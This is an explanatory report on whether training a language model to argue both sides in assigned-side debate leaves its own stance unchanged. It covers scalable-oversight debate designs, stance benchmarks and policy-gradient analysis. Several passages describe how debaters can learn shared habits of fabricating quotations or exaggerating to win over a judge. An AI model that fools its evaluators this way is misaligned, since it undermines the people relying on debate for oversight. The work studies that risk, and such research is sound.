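# Does training a model to argue both sides equally leave its own views unchanged?

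## The claim, the training it concerns and what counts as a model's own view

Debate training rewards a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for winning arguments. Two copies of the model argue about a question, a judge picks a winner, and training makes the model produce more text like the winner's and less like the loser's. AI safety researchers developed the idea to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. A judge who could not answer a hard question alone might still recognize which of two opposing arguments is sound.

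Suppose a model is trained to argue both sides of thousands of questions, including one about school uniforms. One copy is prompted to argue for requiring them and writes about bullying and the price of clothes, while another is prompted to argue against and writes about self-expression. Afterwards somebody asks the model whether schools should require uniforms, without telling it to take a side. Is its answer the same as it would have been before the training?

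There is an argument that training a model to argue both sides equally should leave its own view unchanged. Practice on the yes side may make the model a little more favourable to uniforms in general, and practice on the no side a little less. If the model argues both sides equally often, and the training pushes equally hard each time, the pushes cancel. A short search found no published statement of this argument, so this version is reconstructed from how the training works. The argument is appealing because a debate between two assigned sides always has one debater on each, so the sides are balanced automatically.

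### How the training works

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described one such training run in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, which the researchers cut down from four answer choices to two. Each debate went like this:

1. The training program draws a question and writes two prompts. One tells the model to argue for answer A, the other for answer B.
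2. The same model writes an argument under each prompt. This is self-play: one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) plays both debaters. In this run neither debater saw the other's argument, while other designs give them several turns.
3. A judge, here another language model without full access to the passage, reads the question, the two answers and the two arguments.
4. The judge's preference becomes the reward. The judge gives each answer a raw score, called a logit. The debater for A receives A's score minus B's, and the debater for B receives the same difference with its sign reversed. If A leads by 1.5, the rewards are +1.5 and −1.5, and they sum to zero whoever wins.
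5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the rewarded text more likely under its prompt and the penalised text less likely. Both changes go into the same weights.

Anthropic at first added a second reward from a model that scores the general quality of a reply, so the two rewards no longer summed to a constant. Further experiments without the second reward gave qualitatively similar results.

The opposite signs in step 4 do not cancel within a single debate. When A wins, the update strengthens an argument for A and weakens an argument for B, and if either change carries over to the model's own view, it favours A. Any cancelling has to happen across debates, with A losing about as much as it wins.

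### Who picks the side

The cancellation argument is about assigned-side debate, in which the prompt assigns each debater a position to defend. Anthropic's run used this setup, and the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes it too, with debaters trained using the judge's confidence in their answer. The argument applies less well to other setups that are also called debate.

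In chosen-side debate, a debater decides which answer to defend. A model will presumably pick the side it already leans towards, so the format doesn't guarantee equal practice on both sides. Sometimes only one debater gets to choose. In the sequential debates of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), one model chose a position and the other had to defend the opposite one. The experimenters then reran the debate with the second model choosing.

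In proposer-critic debate, one player offers an answer and the other argues that it is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that most experiments so far have used symmetric debaters, distinguished only by who speaks first. It recommends unequal roles for open-ended tasks, where somebody has to propose a solution before anyone can argue about it. It also recommends several training updates to the second player for each update to the first. The model practises both defending and attacking whatever it tends to propose, rather than arguing two mirrored sides.

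*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) sets up consultancy with a single model and no opponent. The model tries to persuade the judge of its answer while the judge asks questions to find the correct one. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). An experimenter can still assign the consultant each side equally often, so a version of the cancellation argument applies. But the rewards for the two sides need not mirror each other, since a good consultant can convince the judge of yes in one session and of no in another.

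### The 2018 proposal

The original debate proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer, without being assigned a side. They then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides who said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving et al. hoped that, if this is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

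In the debate setup Irving and colleagues proposed, the agents choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. They discussed this under the heading "No one is forced to lie" and counted it as a reason for optimism, because no agent is then rewarded by design for fooling the human. When sides are assigned and the question has a right answer, one debater in every debate has to defend a wrong answer, and its reward rises when the judge believes that answer.

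"AI Safety via Debate" assigned sides in its experiment for a practical reason. If a debater assigned to be honest beats every liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent trained to play well should learn it. In the experiment, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed it to a judge one pixel at a time, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified 59.4% of images correctly from six random pixels, and 88.9% when the debaters picked the six pixels. The experiment can't show whether debating changes a model's views, because the players were search procedures with no learned weights and had no views to change. For a similar game between people, the paper suggests picking sides at random, since both debaters might otherwise be inclined to be honest.

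The two designs also differ in purpose. The 2018 game is meant to produce the answer an agent states at the start, so nobody needs to run the rest of the debate after training. Training is supposed to move that answer towards the truth. When sides are assigned, the prompt dictates the debater's opening answer, and the game is meant to produce the judge's verdict. The answer the model would have given unprompted plays no part in this game, so any change to it would be a side effect of training.

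The 2018 paper's section on symmetry is the closest thing to the cancellation argument in this literature, but it is about fairness between the players. Using the same weights for both debaters makes them equally strong, and playing each debate twice with the turn order reversed removes any advantage of going first. Later experiments use similar measures. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has both debaters write at the same time, then swaps the order of their arguments, to limit the judge's bias towards a position in the transcript. These measures make the verdict fairer, but they don't guarantee anything about what the debater will say after the debate.

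### Measuring a model's own view

In this report, a model's own view is the answer it gives when the prompt assigns it no side. This definition describes behaviour and leaves open whether the model believes anything. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) makes the same distinction between assigned and neutral roles in an experiment where two copies of a model argue opposing viewpoints and try to persuade a third, neutral copy.

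Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one answer doesn't establish a model's view. The natural measure is the share of answers to neutral prompts that favour a position. If 70 of 100 answers favour uniforms, the model's view is 70% in favour. Stance drift is the change in that share between the start and the end of training.

The prompts need to vary as well. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) split the apparent yes-no lean of several Claude models into the effect of the answer word and the effect of option order. Both effects were well away from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Claude Opus 5 in its "max" setting. A researcher who used one fixed wording could therefore mistake a change in sensitivity to wording for a change of view. The type of task matters too. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 follows requests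 to write from a climate-moderate position better than GPT-5.4 mini does, yet the two are equally unwilling to take that position when the user wants an opinion. Some models also decline to answer. *MillStone* (2025), which tested nine models on controversial issues, reports that Claude Opus 4 often refused to pick a side even when a neutral prompt explicitly asked it to, though it strongly opposed school uniforms.

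Testing models on open-ended writing avoids some of this, since people ask chatbots for essays far more often than they give them questionnaires. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It combines 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots into about 2.5 million prompts, such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue. Each issue is worded in three ways: neutrally, as a good idea and as a bad idea. The experiments used 1,000 of the request templates, and a language model sorted every response into one of six classes: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or refusal. The classifier often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook pro for con.

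Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a clear default stance on an issue when at least half of its responses to the neutral prompts fall into one class. All ten models they tested had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the 212 issues, ranging from 156 issues for Llama-3.1-8B to 180 for GPT-4o-mini. These counts include cases where the majority of responses were neutral and one case where the majority were refusals. Without those cases, the models leaned one way or the other on 43% to 52% of issues, including some, like domestic violence, where hardly anyone would want balance.

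The ten models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six newer models in July and August 2026. It used 107 policy propositions (97 from Swedish voter guides and 10 of its own) and 77 of the IssueBench templates, translated into Swedish.

| Model | Propositions with a clear tendency | Of these, neutral | Of these, in favour |
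|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 84 (78.5%) | 77 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 (65.4%) | 43 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 59 (55.1%) | 9 | 50 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 53 (49.5%) | 22 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 (48.6%) | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 (45.8%) | 11 | 38 |

Only the GPT model exceeds 70%, mostly because it writes balanced text. This doesn't show that models have become less opinionated, because the two studies differ in issues and language, and the "neutral" prompts in the Swedish study state the proposition (an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", for example), which invites agreement. That may be why no model had a majority against any proposition. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not finished checking their automatic classifier against human coders. The 70% figure is best read as a result about ten older models and English prompts. Current models still have measurable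 defaults on many issues, though how many depends a good deal on the test.

Both studies also show that instructions can usually override a model's default stance. The six newer models complied 97% to 99% of the time when told to write against a proposition, and 83% to 93% of the time when told to write in favour. So a model can argue for a side it doesn't hold, as assigned-side debate requires. In IssueBench, however, the more uniformly positive a model was about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request (a correlation of −0.58). A debater with a strong lean may therefore start out arguing one side worse than the other.

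### Four things that could happen

Suppose a model starts at 70% yes on two questions, uniforms and homework. In training, the no side wins most debates about uniforms, and the yes side wins most debates about homework. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the possible results of measuring the model's view again after training.

| Outcome | Uniforms (no wins more) | Homework (yes wins more) |
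|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% yes | 70% yes |
| Drift toward the side that wins more | 55% yes | 85% yes |
| Flattening | 55% yes | 55% yes |
| Change in honesty | 70% yes, with less honest support | 70% yes, with less honest support |

The cancellation argument predicts the first row. The uniforms question alone cannot distinguish drift toward the winning side from flattening, which is drift toward an even split. Telling them apart requires questions like homework, where the winning side is the one the model already favoured.

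Flattening can take two forms. A model might write balanced essays, or it might write one-sided essays that argue yes half the time and no the other half. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that an average near zero on their scale fits either case. Grok 4.3, for example, gave a mixture of responses on a third legal gender, with 12 in favour, 25 neutral and 37 against. On a factual question, both forms make the model less accurate. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar problem in their own debate design. They wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and can justify it, but saw that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

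The percentages would not show a change in honesty. The model might still favour uniforms 70% of the time but support either answer with exaggerated claims or invented quotations. Anthropic guarded against one version of this by checking the debaters' quotations against the passage and telling the judge to trust only those that matched. Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both agents for honesty instead, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the agents could collude on consistent lies. Balanced practice doesn't solve this problem, because if exaggeration wins debates for both yes and no, the model learns it from both roles.

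## The mathematics of equal training on both sides

Writing the cancellation argument as an equation shows which assumptions it depends on. The derivations in this section are this report's own except where a source is cited, but they start from standard reinforcement learning formulas.

### The argument as an equation

Suppose we ask a model one question, with two possible answers A and B, many times under a neutral prompt. Let v be the log-odds of A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A answers to B answers. If the model answers A half the time, v is 0. At 70% v is about 0.85, and at 90% it is about 2.20. A move from 50% to 70% changes v by the same amount as a move from 50% to 30%, but in the opposite direction, so it is easy to see whether two shifts cancel.

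After each batch of debates, training makes a small change to the model's weights. As long as the changes are small, their effects on v simply add up:

Δv ≈ S_A + S_B

Here S_A is the change in v from updates on texts written for side A, and S_B is the change from updates on texts written for side B. According to the cancellation argument, S_A = −S_B, which requires four assumptions.

1. The model practises both sides of this question equally often. Balance over the whole set of questions isn't enough, since a model could then argue yes on uniforms every time and no on homework every time.
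2. The updates are equally strong on both sides. Their strength depends on the rewards, on what the trainer subtracts from the rewards, and on details such as the length of the texts.
3. Carry-over is mirrored, so that practice for A raises v by as much as equally strong practice for B lowers it.
4. The steps are small enough for the effects to add. Over thousands of updates, what a model learns from an A debate may depend on the B debates that came before it, and the opponent changes too, because it is the same model.

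The view v also stays unchanged if training under a side-assigning prompt has no effect on neutral answers, because S_A and S_B are then both zero. An experiment that found no stance drift would therefore confirm the cancellation argument only if it also showed that one-sided training moves v.

### Does the easier side get more reward?

Under the standard algorithm, the model does not drift towards A just because A is easier to defend. The second assumption can look weak here because, if A wins 70 debates out of 100, training rewards texts for A 70 times and texts for B only 30 times.

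The standard algorithm is the policy gradient. The "policy" is the model seen as a set of probabilities: π(y|q,s) is the probability that it writes text y when the prompt contains question q and assigns side s. On average, an update moves the weights in the direction

E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y|q,s)]

where r is the reward, b is a baseline that the trainer subtracts, and ∇ log π(y|q,s) is the change in the weights that makes text y more likely. The difference r − b is the advantage. E stands for the average over the texts the model writes.

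If every text for side A earned the same reward c, the average update would be c times E[∇ log π(y|q,A)], which is zero. The probabilities of all possible texts must sum to one, so training cannot make all of them more likely at once. In symbols, Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0.

Suppose a model told to defend A writes about bullying 80% of the time and about the price of clothes 20% of the time, and always gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, each bullying text raises the log-odds of writing about bullying by 0.2, and each text about prices lowers them by 0.8. (Rarer texts cause bigger changes because the model has more to adjust.) Over 100 debates, the bullying texts raise the log-odds by 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the price texts lower them by 20 × 0.8 = 16. These changes cancel, and they would still cancel if every reward were 1,000.

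So a high win rate for A does not move v by itself. Because the prompt fixes the side, training can only compare texts for A with other texts for A. Trainers can also give each side its own baseline, since the side is part of the prompt. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives the usual rule that a baseline may depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the model picks. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) write in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, on fresh samples, a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average.

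In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built self-play training this way for three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The program keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game as a baseline, and subtracts it from that role's reward to get a role-centred advantage. For the debates that side A wins 70% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the baseline would be 0.7 for side A and 0.3 for side B.

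| Result | Debates out of 100 | Weight on A's text | Weight on B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 70 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| B wins | 30 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Total upward weight | | 70 × 0.3 = 21 | 30 × 0.7 = 21 |
| Total downward weight | | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |

Each side gets an upward weight of 0.21 per debate and a downward weight of 0.21. The upward weights are equal because A wins more often than B but gains less from each win. At any win rate p, the upward and downward weights are both p(1 − p) for each side.

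Using one baseline of 0.5 for both roles does not bias the gradient on fresh samples with assigned roles. The shared baseline differs from the role-centred one by a constant, +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, and a constant adds nothing to the gradient on average. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains social language agents by self-play, warns that a shared baseline leads to "biased gradients" when the roles have unequal chances, but that is too strong for this case.

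The shared baseline does add noise. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, is 0.25 with the shared baseline and 0.21 with the role-centred one at a 70/30 split. At 95/5, it is 0.25 and about 0.05. Noise can damage training. When Liu and colleagues trained without role baselines, the model stopped reasoning before it moved, with its reasoning traces shrinking from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With role baselines, the score rose from 40% to 47%. They attribute the collapse to the variance of the updates. The average of zero holds over many debates, so a single training run with noisy updates could still drift in either direction on a particular question.

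Many trainers also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and then divides. In the example, a win for A is then worth +0.65 and a loss −1.53, while for B a win is worth +1.53 and a loss −0.65. The totals are still equal, at 0.46 per side, but the larger weights go to A's losing responses and B's winning ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that GRPO penalises failures more than it reinforces successes when success is common, and does the reverse when success is rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a single success in a group of 16 gets a weight of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

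In debate, the model therefore learns the easy side mainly by avoiding its few losing arguments and the hard side mainly by copying its few winning ones. This could be a problem when B is the wrong answer. If the rare wins for B come from invented quotations or the judge's mistakes, training gives those arguments the largest positive weight in the run.

### Which arguments win matters more than which side

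If the win rate drops out, what could move v? For each text y, let k(y) be the amount by which v would change if training made that text slightly more likely under its own prompt. Among texts for A, a passionate plea for uniforms presumably has a positive k and a lukewarm one a negative k, because the average over everything the model writes for A is zero (for the same reason as before). Let d_A be the average k of winning texts for A minus the average k of losing texts for A, and define d_B in the same way for B. For a step size η, the policy gradient then gives, per debate,

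Δv ≈ η p(1 − p)(d_A + d_B)

The win rate p appears only in a factor that both sides share, so it affects the size of the change but not whether the change favors A or B. The direction depends on d_A + d_B, which measures what distinguishes winners from losers within each side.

If the judge rewards passionate arguments equally for both answers, d_A is positive, d_B is negative by the same amount, and v doesn't change. If the judge prefers mild arguments on both sides, the signs swap and the two terms still cancel. But if the judge applies different standards, rewarding passion in a case for A and concessions in a case for B, both terms are positive and the model drifts towards A, even if each side wins exactly half its debates.

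So under this design an unequal win rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for stance drift. Win rates alone therefore can't reliably predict drift, although they are much easier to measure than d_A and d_B. It also means that the second and third assumptions on the list are really about which kinds of arguments the judge favors.

All of this depends on fresh samples, assigned sides, and learning from losses as well as wins. Each of these can fail in practice.

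### Training on winning texts only

The simplest kind of self-play training discards the losing side's text. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained each of two open models on a game in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, while the defender tries to guess the word. Negative advantages made the training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability, so they trained each role only on the games it had won. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes a similar filter that keeps whole dialogues with above-average scores. In a debate, the two sides' rewards always sum to zero, so no dialogue as a whole scores above average, and the trainer has to select the winner's text instead.

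If 100 debates split 70/30, this leaves 70 texts for A and 30 for B. That looks like the unequal practice the objection was about. Whether it matters depends on who wrote the texts and what the prompts contain.

If the model has just written the texts and makes one small update, the imbalance has no effect on average. Keeping winners and dropping losers is the same as a policy gradient with r = 1 for a win, r = 0 for a loss and b = 0, and the baseline makes no difference on average when the samples are fresh. Intuitively, the winners for A are much like what the model would have written for A anyway, because most texts for A win, so training on each one changes the model little. The winners for B are less typical, so each one changes it more. Multiplying the share of texts that win by the change per winner again gives equal products, 0.7 × 0.3 for A and 0.3 × 0.7 for B.

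Texts from human debaters or another model have a different effect, because each one also teaches the model to write like its author, so 70 examples of arguing for A outweigh 30 of arguing for B. Cheng and colleagues started by training their models to imitate winning games played by GPT-4. They averaged over each role's winning games separately and gave each average half the weight, so a role with more wins did not count for more.

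The self-play stage used the same half-and-half weighting, where it is less obviously right. Averaging each side separately evens out the number of texts, but on fresh texts it gives the harder side a stronger push than the easier one, in a ratio of 7 to 3 (leaving aside the advantage weights in the objective).

One way to avoid the problem of one side winning more often is to compare only speeches for the same side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built their training pairs this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

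### Training on old samples

The policy gradient also assumes that the current version of the model wrote the texts it learns from. This is rarely true in large training systems because, according to *Stable Asynchrony*, text generation and training inevitably get out of step, which makes the training "off-policy". Trainers can correct for this exactly by multiplying each text's weight by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. But *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that this ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with the length of the text, so trainers usually limit it or leave it out.

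Without the exact correction, E[∇ log π(y|q,s)] is no longer zero, so a constant baseline changes the expected gradient. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by δ is the same as adding ordinary imitation of the stored texts, weighted by δ.

When A wins 70% of the time, a shared baseline of 0.5 is 0.2 too low for side A and 0.2 too high for side B. Training therefore imitates the stored texts for A with a weight of 0.2 and pushes the model away from the stored texts for B with the same weight. If imitating arguments for A makes a model favour A, both effects favour the side that wins more. With old samples and a shared baseline, a 70/30 win rate alone can therefore move v, as the original objection claimed. The effect should be weak when the samples are only a few updates old, because the model would still write almost the same texts. Its direction is also less certain then,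 because imitation pulls the model back towards its state a few updates earlier. The effect would be stronger with a stockpile of old debates.

Role-centred baselines remove the constant, which solves most of the problem but not all of it. Cao and colleagues prove that without the exact correction, training can converge to the best policy only if the trainer combines a suitable baseline, such as the group average, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

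Training on losing texts can also make the model unstable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) considers rewards of +1 and −1 on stored texts with no correction. The positive part of the update stops once the model reproduces the winners, but the negative part keeps lowering the probability of the losers until the model breaks. Early stopping, baselines and penalties for straying all help, but they work by partly ignoring the losing texts. In debate training, that moves the method closer to training on winners only.

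Clipping is the usual way to limit the probability ratio. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) describes how clipping affects wins and losses. A text with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a text with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, these limits are 1.2 and 0.8. In the 70/30 example, B's wins (+0.7) and A's losses (−0.7) have the largest weights, so they should reach their limits first. Clipping would then help A by reducing both the encouragement for B and the discouragement for A.

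This effect is probably small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, and never more than 0.2% in their own runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. For those settings, they calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But they studied upper clipping on maths problems, and nobody seems to have made the same calculation for debates.

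### When the debater picks the side

The constant-reward result fails outright in chosen-side debate, because the side is now something the model chooses. Suppose one debater picks A with probability π(A) and B with probability π(B), the opponent has to take the other side, and A wins with probability p whoever defends it. The chooser's expected reward is π(A)p + π(B)(1 − p). The gradient of this with respect to the log-odds of choosing A is

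π(A)π(B)(2p − 1)

If the model starts out choosing A 50% of the time and p = 0.7, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. A step of size 1 would raise the probability of choosing A to about 52.5%, and every later step pushes the same way. A model that starts out choosing B 90% of the time gets a weaker push of 0.036 in the same direction. If p stays at 0.7, the model ends up always choosing A.

This push acts on the choice itself, and asking a debater which answer it wants to defend is similar to asking it a neutral question, so we should expect the model's own answer to drift towards the winning side. Whether this is a fault depends on why A wins. If A wins because it is true, the drift is what Irving and colleagues wanted debate to produce, but if the judge is biased towards A, the model has learned that bias.

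A trainer could accidentally remove the incentive to pick the better answer by carrying role-centred baselines over from assigned-side debate. If the program subtracts 0.7 whenever the model chose A and 0.3 whenever it chose B, the expected advantage of both choices is zero, so training no longer pushes the model toward either. This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on what the model chose. In assigned-side debate, a separate baseline for each side only reduces noise, because the model doesn't choose its side.

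### Equal practice can still flatten a view

The model's starting point can also make the two pushes unequal.

Suppose a trainer strips out the prompts that assign sides and fine-tunes the model on essays for A and B in equal numbers, all written in response to the same neutral question. This is plain imitation. With a step size of 1, each essay for A raises v by 1 − π(A), and each essay for B lowers it by π(A). (This treats the model's answer as a single choice between A and B, which is a simplification.)

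If a model argues for A 50% of the time, an essay for A pushes it by +0.5 and an essay for B by −0.5, so the two cancel. If it argues for A 90% of the time, the pushes are +0.1 and −0.9. The essay for A hardly changes this model because it already argues for A, while the essay for B changes it a lot because it rarely argues for B. The average push is −0.4, and it reaches zero only when the model reaches 50%. Balanced text therefore weakens the model's view, and the stronger the view was at the start, the larger the push.

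If the trainer keeps only the winning essays, 70% of them argue for A, and the push on the 90% model is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2. The push is zero for a model that favours A 70% of the time. The 90% model moves away from A, even though A wins most of the debates, because it started out favouring A more often than A wins. A model that started at 50% would move up towards 70% on the same essays. An experimenter who tested only models with strong views could easily mistake the movement away from A for a bias against the winning side.

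| Starting view | Push from balanced text | Push from winners only (70/30) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for A | 0 | +0.2 |
| 70% for A | −0.2 | 0 |
| 90% for A | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Side labels should prevent most of this. When the prompt says "argue for B", the model can learn to write that essay without changing what it does under a neutral prompt. But if a tenth of every push still carried over to neutral answers, the model at 90% would get a first push of −0.04 instead of −0.4. It would move more slowly, but still toward 50%. How much carries over is an empirical question, and the fine-tuning experiments in a later section bear on it.

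Flattening is therefore expected from training by imitation, which includes fine-tuning on debate transcripts, training on other people's debates, and reusing old samples with a baseline that is too low. Policy-gradient training on fresh samples with labelled sides does not imitate, and to first order it does not cause flattening.

Equal training may still have a smaller effect beyond first order. Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards drawn by coin toss, as a completely random debate judge would give. The advantages average to zero, so to first order the models should not change. Yet their entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. For a policy with just two options and no clipping, they calculate that random rewards make the policy more lopsided on average if the favoured option has a probability below 82.4%, and less lopsided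 above that, so a 90% preference would weaken slightly.

These changes are proportional to the square of the step size, so they should be small per update. They also concern the options the model chooses between during training, whereas a debater with an assigned side never practises the neutral answer. The result mainly shows that training can still change a model when its updates average to zero.

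### Habits that help both sides

The argument so far has been about the direction of the model's view, where A and B pull opposite ways. Plenty of what a debater learns has no such direction. Split the effect of training on each side into two parts, a shared part u and an opposed part d:

effect of A debates = u + d

effect of B debates = u − d

total = 2u

When a model trains equally on both sides, the opposed parts of the two updates cancel and the shared part doubles. Exaggeration can be part of what the two sides share, so neither balanced practice nor role-centred baselines stop a debater from learning it.

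As an invented example, suppose a debater fabricates a quotation in 20% of its texts, and a fabricated quotation raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The chance rises from 68% to 78% for side A and from 28% to 38% for side B, so the overall win rates are 70% and 30%. The upward push on the log-odds of fabricating is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 for each side, which adds up to 0.032 per debate regardless of the difference in win rates.

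A zero-sum game can still teach the model to fabricate, because the rewards sum to zero but the changes to the model don't. A fabrication that wins gets a positive weight whichever side used it. The opponent's honest text gets a negative weight, which also makes honesty a little less likely next time. Eventually both copies fabricate, so neither has an edge and the win rates are the same as they were at the start.

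Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that shared habits build up in self-play, though in their case the habits were useful. Their model won between 50% and 52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so at any given moment it seemed to be barely improving. Over the whole run, one model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, even though none of the training was on benchmark problems. A language model classified the reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records from late in training and in 71% of the solutions to maths problems. Expected-value calculation carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. These games had fixed rules and could be won only by playing better, whereas a debater can also win by fooling the judge.

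Nobody in these self-play studies seems to have checked for the bad habits. Cheng and colleagues say they don't know whether their models learned to cheat or bluff, and they warn developers to test for it. The only reliable remedy is for the judge to catch habits such as fabricating quotations and mark the debater down. Training then discourages those habits on both sides, and the gains in honesty add up just as the bad habits would.

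Some shared habits also affect measurements of the model's own view. Debate training rewards one-sided writing, whichever side it is. Suppose that before training, 40% of the essays a model writes in response to neutral prompts argue for A, 20% argue for B and 40% are balanced. After training, it writes no balanced essays but still favours A by two to one. The share of essays for A has risen from 40% to 67%, while v, the log-odds of A against B, hasn't changed. A researcher who reported only the share for A would see a large drift towards A. Overconfidence has a similar effect, since a model that used to say "probably A" now says "A". The safest course is to report the balance between A and B separately from the share of neutral answers.

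### What each training design should do

The predictions below are for a model that starts at 90% for A, on a question where A wins 70% of debates. They assume that training under prompts that assign a side carries over at least a little to neutral answers, and that the judge favors the same kinds of arguments on both sides. If the judge favors different kinds of arguments on each side, the model's views can drift in either direction under any design that learns from verdicts. Every design that rewards or selects winners should strengthen habits that win debates for both sides.

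| Training design | Predicted effect on the model's own view |
|---|---|
| Assigned sides, fresh samples, role-centred advantages | Stays near 90% |
| Assigned sides, fresh samples, one baseline for both sides | Stays near 90% on average, with more random variation |
| Assigned sides, preference pairs within one side | Stays near 90% |
| Assigned sides, old samples, one baseline for both sides | Probably rises above 90%, more so with older samples |
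| Assigned sides, slightly old samples, role-centred advantages and clipping | Stays near 90%, perhaps with a small rise |
| Winners only, sides labelled, model's own fresh texts | Stays near 90% if the trainer pools the texts, and may fall if each side counts for half |
| Winners only, no side labels | Falls towards 70% |
| Equal numbers of texts for A and B, no side labels | Falls towards 50% |
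| Debater chooses its side and the opponent takes the other | Rises towards 100% |

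## Experiments on which side wins a debate

The examples so far assumed that one side wins 70% of the debates on a question. Real debates can be more lopsided, even when the debaters are equally skilled. The experiments below all used models with no debate training, so they show which side a judge favours at the start of training. The balance may shift later, for example if critics come to dominate proposers.

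### Moral questions without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, staged debates on subjective questions. They began with 250 moral scenarios (should a scientist keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction?) and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its prior view. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 of the 300. The results therefore apply to questions on which models have stable views.

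Each of the four models debated every other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. In the simultaneous debates, where neither debater sees the other's latest speech, each pair debated each question twice, swapping positions, and the judge read every debate in two orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. Every model defended each position equally often, so a position could not win more just because stronger models defended it.

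On the average question, the judge still picked the same stance in 84.5% of its verdicts. The figure was 85.9% in sequential debates (12 verdicts per question) and 77.7% in consultancy (8 verdicts). These figures slightly overstate the asymmetry because they count whichever stance won more often. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 58%, 61% and 64% respectively, so the asymmetry is still large. Defending the popular stance gave about the same advantage as being the strongest debater against the weakest. In simultaneous debates, those were o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3 beat Gemini 80% of the time.

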